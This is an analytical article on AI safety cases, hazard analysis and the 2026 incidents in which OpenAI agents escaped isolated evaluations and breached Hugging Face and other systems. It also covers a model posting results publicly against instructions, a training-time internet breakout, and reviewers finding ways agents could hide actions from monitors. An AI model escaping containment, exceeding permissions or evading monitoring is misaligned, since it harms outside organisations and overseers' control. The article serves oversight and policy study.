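- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time.
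- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, staff start a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

These rules name people who can stop a training run, and the automatic pause works even if nobody is watching the run. But the rules apply only to reinforcement learning, and the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found was in the internal use of a finished agent. OpenAI partly addressed this gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools.

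In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the September guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but wasn't sure they would be enough.

### What safety engineers think is missing

Six months before OpenAI published its guidelines, three researchers at York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI field was using the term "safety case" without much of the method. They object mainly to the timing. In other industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of a project and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most work on AI safety cases concerns the decision to deploy, and the argument is often that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any.

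Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test the engines, but people trust them mainly because of careful decisions made throughout the design. For AI, a full safety case would also include earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training text or whether to build a model whose reasoning is hard to read.

The comparison is slightly unfair to developers, because nobody designs a model's abilities the way engineers design an engine, so developers have to rely more on testing. But that reliance makes it more important to record earlier decisions, since a model that recognises tests could pass them and still be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also included development from the start, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers briefly discuss earlier stages.

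OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by requiring an argument before the training run. But they still treat reinforcement learning separately from pretraining and deployment, and Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety case by stage. A fault can easily pass from one stage to the next. For instance, a model might learn about cheating in pretraining, cheat during reinforcement learning and cause harm only after release.

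The York researchers also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made, much as happened with the Nimrod. They see the same worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that safety cases distort people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The best protection against this in OpenAI's guidelines is probably the dissent report, as long as its author won't be fired for losing the argument. Some former staff doubt that the company has the right culture. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of its safety reports, said it wasn't taking enough care as it moved from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

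### Can these methods cope with AI?

One reason for doubt is that the worst outcomes have never happened, so there is no accident record to learn from. Physicists had no record of the atmosphere igniting either, but they could still examine how it might. STPA doesn't need probabilities to find unsafe actions, but a company may need them to decide which to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because they thought any estimates from public data would look more precise than they were.

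Developers have better data than outsiders. They can measure how many alerts go unanswered for 30 minutes, how old their exceptions to the access rules are, and how much code each reviewer has to check, even if no agent has ever done serious damage. They can also compare their hazard models with the sequences of events in the 2026 incidents. Carlucci and colleagues suggest showing these figures to auditors in confidence and publishing only totals, because the details could help an attacker.

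AI systems also change while people analyse them. A chemical plant stays much the same until somebody modifies it, but a model changes throughout training, so a hazard analysis of last month's version may be out of date. But much of what STPA describes lasts longer than one model, including who approves a run, who receives the alerts and how long a decision takes. Analysts can keep that part of the analysis and recheck the rest at each stage.

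This reply is less convincing if the model gains an ability that changes the control structure itself, such as influencing the people who supervise it. FRAM assumes that every part of the system, human or technical, is doing its best under imperfect conditions, and a model that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate that assumption. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would work for an AI as capable as people, because there can't yet be any evidence on the question.

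The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which could have skewed the list. The two loss-of-control studies share an author, Sean Fillingham, so they aren't fully independent. Carlucci and colleagues say other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They say this is normal for such methods, and that the point of writing the judgements down is to let other people check them. That is fair, but the two hospital teams also wrote everything down and still listed mostly different failures. A developer would do better to have a second team, preferably from outside, do the analysis separately.

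OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against the company, and whether monitors would notice if they did. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approved of the choice of assessors but complained that the agreements give them less access than employees have, although Altman had promised them the same. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

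## What did the test accidents and pauses at AI developers in 2026 show?

OpenAI brought in its outside assessors after several of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents left an isolated test at the company and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test to measure how well models could hack and find out which safeguards its models would need.

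An evaluation like this is a risky experiment because the container has to withstand the ability being tested, and nobody knows how strong that ability is until afterwards. More safeguards would have made the test safer, but the results would have shown less about what the model could do without them, so OpenAI used fewer than it does for its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the usual ChatGPT instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

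The choice of tasks mattered too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. The agents had no good way to give up. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking about it or stopping safely.

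### The alert and the restart

OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents moving through the company's network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it, and resumed evaluations on 7 July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report. By 8 July, agents had internet access again.

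Staff can compare the cost of stopping a test with the risk of continuing. Let c be the cost of stopping, H the cost of an accident and p the chance of an accident if the test continues. Stopping is cheaper on average when p exceeds c/H, provided that stopping would prevent the accident. Suppose stopping an evaluation wastes $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $20 million. Staff should stop unless they think the chance of a break-in is below 0.5%.

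If only 1 in 1,000 alerts leads to a break-in, it would be reasonable to continue after an alert until somebody has investigated it. But the responders had already investigated this one and found real misbehaviour, which makes the decision to continue harder to defend.

The restart on 7 July seems like the more instructive mistake. The repairs would have been enough for one faulty service, but the hazard was closer to a group of persistent agents with a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. They therefore restarted with a hazard model that left out much of the problem, whereas staff at the Soviet plant that resumed production before installing its third filter knew which safeguard was missing.

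OpenAI also had a system that reads a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI had already improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

Without that system, OpenAI was slow to discover what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated separately, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of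 the June decision comes from OpenAI alone.

Developers other than OpenAI had similar accidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. It is hard to say how common such accidents were, because a developer may find its own only after somebody else's prompts it to look.

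### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped some of its work at least four times during the year:

| When in 2026 | What stopped | What changed before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Some weeks before 20 July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | New tests based on its failures, and monitoring of whole sessions |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation, attacks on OpenAI's own defences and wider monitoring |
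| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards |
| Late September to 1 October | Training and testing of the most capable models | No internet access during training, and further attacks on the defences |

The first pause came after a model got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered. In one case it published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only in an internal chat. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from these failures and trained it to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

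OpenAI then repeated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. One missed command would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but it did no harm because it timed out. A hazard analyst would probably rate this near miss by what the command could have done.

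OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. So one part of the company had learned to monitor whole sessions while another was running evaluations without such monitoring.

OpenAI's August measures were a selective form of avoidance. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical hacking ability, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. They moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. They kept the largest run on hold while they did smaller ones, much as physicists approach criticality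 in steps. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI also made pausing the default response to serious alerts. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an agent could still continue for an hour before anyone stops it. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

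### The September breakout

In September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet and reached another company's chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the date as 20 September, while a Reuters story, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives the 2nd. The two dates probably refer to one event, since both are for the event that led to the pause, so one of them may be a mistake. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* also reports that OpenAI described the breakout at the time as the first of its kind since July. OpenAI would hardly have said that about a breakout on the 20th if it had known of a similar one on the 2nd, though it could have discovered an earlier one later.

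OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Cutting off internet access during training is elimination, the strongest level in the hierarchy of controls, at least for harm that has to travel over the internet. But it only works if no connection remains. After the July incident, OpenAI had reduced the number of connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and checking identities. During the September pause, it had AI agents attack its training systems to look for ways out. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave them some internet access.

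Without this test, OpenAI might reasonably have believed that its models were offline. A chemist can confirm that there is no ether in the lab by looking in the cupboard, but a developer has to analyse every connection to know whether it has eliminated the hazard. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

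Going offline also leaves some dangers in place. The July agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, and a model could do similar damage inside the company without internet access. OpenAI has built an offline collection of web pages for training, but many of the models will eventually need to use live websites for customers, so part of the danger is only postponed. OpenAI says the ban will last until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it didn't say what those safeguards would be.

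METR and Redwood had meanwhile found other weaknesses. Each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, and they announced the results on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and another could have let them exceed their intended permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. They had judged the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review.

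OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could edit to remove sensitive information. Still, the review found weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unreported, which is a good argument for outside review.

### Did the pauses work?

A pause prevents accidents in the paused work only until that work resumes. Suppose a developer trains models for 50 weeks a year, with the same small chance of an accident each week. A two-week pause removes about 4% of the year's risk, or none if the developer makes up the missed training. Changes that halve the weekly chance of an accident remove about half the year's risk.

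The restarts fit this pattern. In July, OpenAI repaired one service, and agents had internet access again within about a day. After the broader changes in August, the next breakout that OpenAI counted as similar came weeks later and seems to have done much less damage. However, the models, tasks and monitoring differed, and nobody ran the same models with the old safeguards for comparison. OpenAI's attempt to reproduce earlier failures comes closest to a controlled test, but it was small, and a model may not repeat a failure when the test is rerun.

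The number of incidents is also uncertain. After reviewing past activity, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these cases may have been trivial, but outsiders can't easily tell. The incidents show that isolated tests can fail and that staff can misjudge a warning, but they are much weaker evidence of how often either happens or which of the new safeguards helps most.

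### Does one developer's pause lower the total risk?

A developer that stops a dangerous test removes its own contribution to the risk, whatever its competitors do. Suppose five developers each independently have a 4% chance over some period of an accident that seriously harms outsiders. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. The effect of a pause depends on how the others respond:

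| What the developers do | Chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|
| All five continue | 18.5% |
| One stops and the others carry on as before | 15.1% |
| One stops, and a rival speeds up until its own risk doubles | 18.6% |
| All five continue, but halve their own risk | 9.6% |

In this example, a pause by one developer helps a little unless it makes a rival less careful. A common standard that halves every developer's risk helps more, even though none of them pauses. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that one developer's accident is far worse than another's.

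Anthropic's policy reflects the worry about rivals. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is reasonable if pausing would let less careful rivals take the lead. But every developer can say that about its rivals, and none will pause if they all act on it.

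In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI argued the same month that technical work inside individual companies wouldn't be enough, and that developers needed shared standards for when to slow down or stop.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

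Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer three months ahead would give up half its lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it had made in 12 weeks the year before.

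Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price can reflect many things, so the rise is only weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution.

Amodei thinks a full pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. The Straits Times reports that AI companies, experts and the Trump administration have promoted independent evaluation as a way to advance safely without a slowdown. Evaluation can find weaknesses, as METR and Redwood did, but someone still has to fix them. If fixing them takes longer than training the next model, the developer has to slow down or accept the risk.

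### A shared limit

OpenAI proposed a series of capability limits on the day of Amodei's announcement. Its leaders wrote that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). This is a sensible place to start, given how much OpenAI's monitors missed in July. Common standards would also let careful developers slow down without falling behind competitors. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

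On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits on perplexity and other evaluations, in an essay that Altman endorsed. But he acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

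Persistence and cooperation between agents contributed a lot to the July accident, and a test of text prediction might not detect either. Two models could have the same perplexity, yet one might give up on an impossible task while the other looks for a way out. The other evaluations would have to measure that difference. Developers would also need a way to check each other's results, since a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has the same reason to continue as one with no agreement.

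OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments should do. Amodei's more specific proposal would require developers to assess the risks before training or internal use, and would let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release. European law already requires developers to report serious incidents with some advanced models, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage in July was only for internal research, so the European duty may not have applied to it, while Amodei's rules could have applied before the first test.
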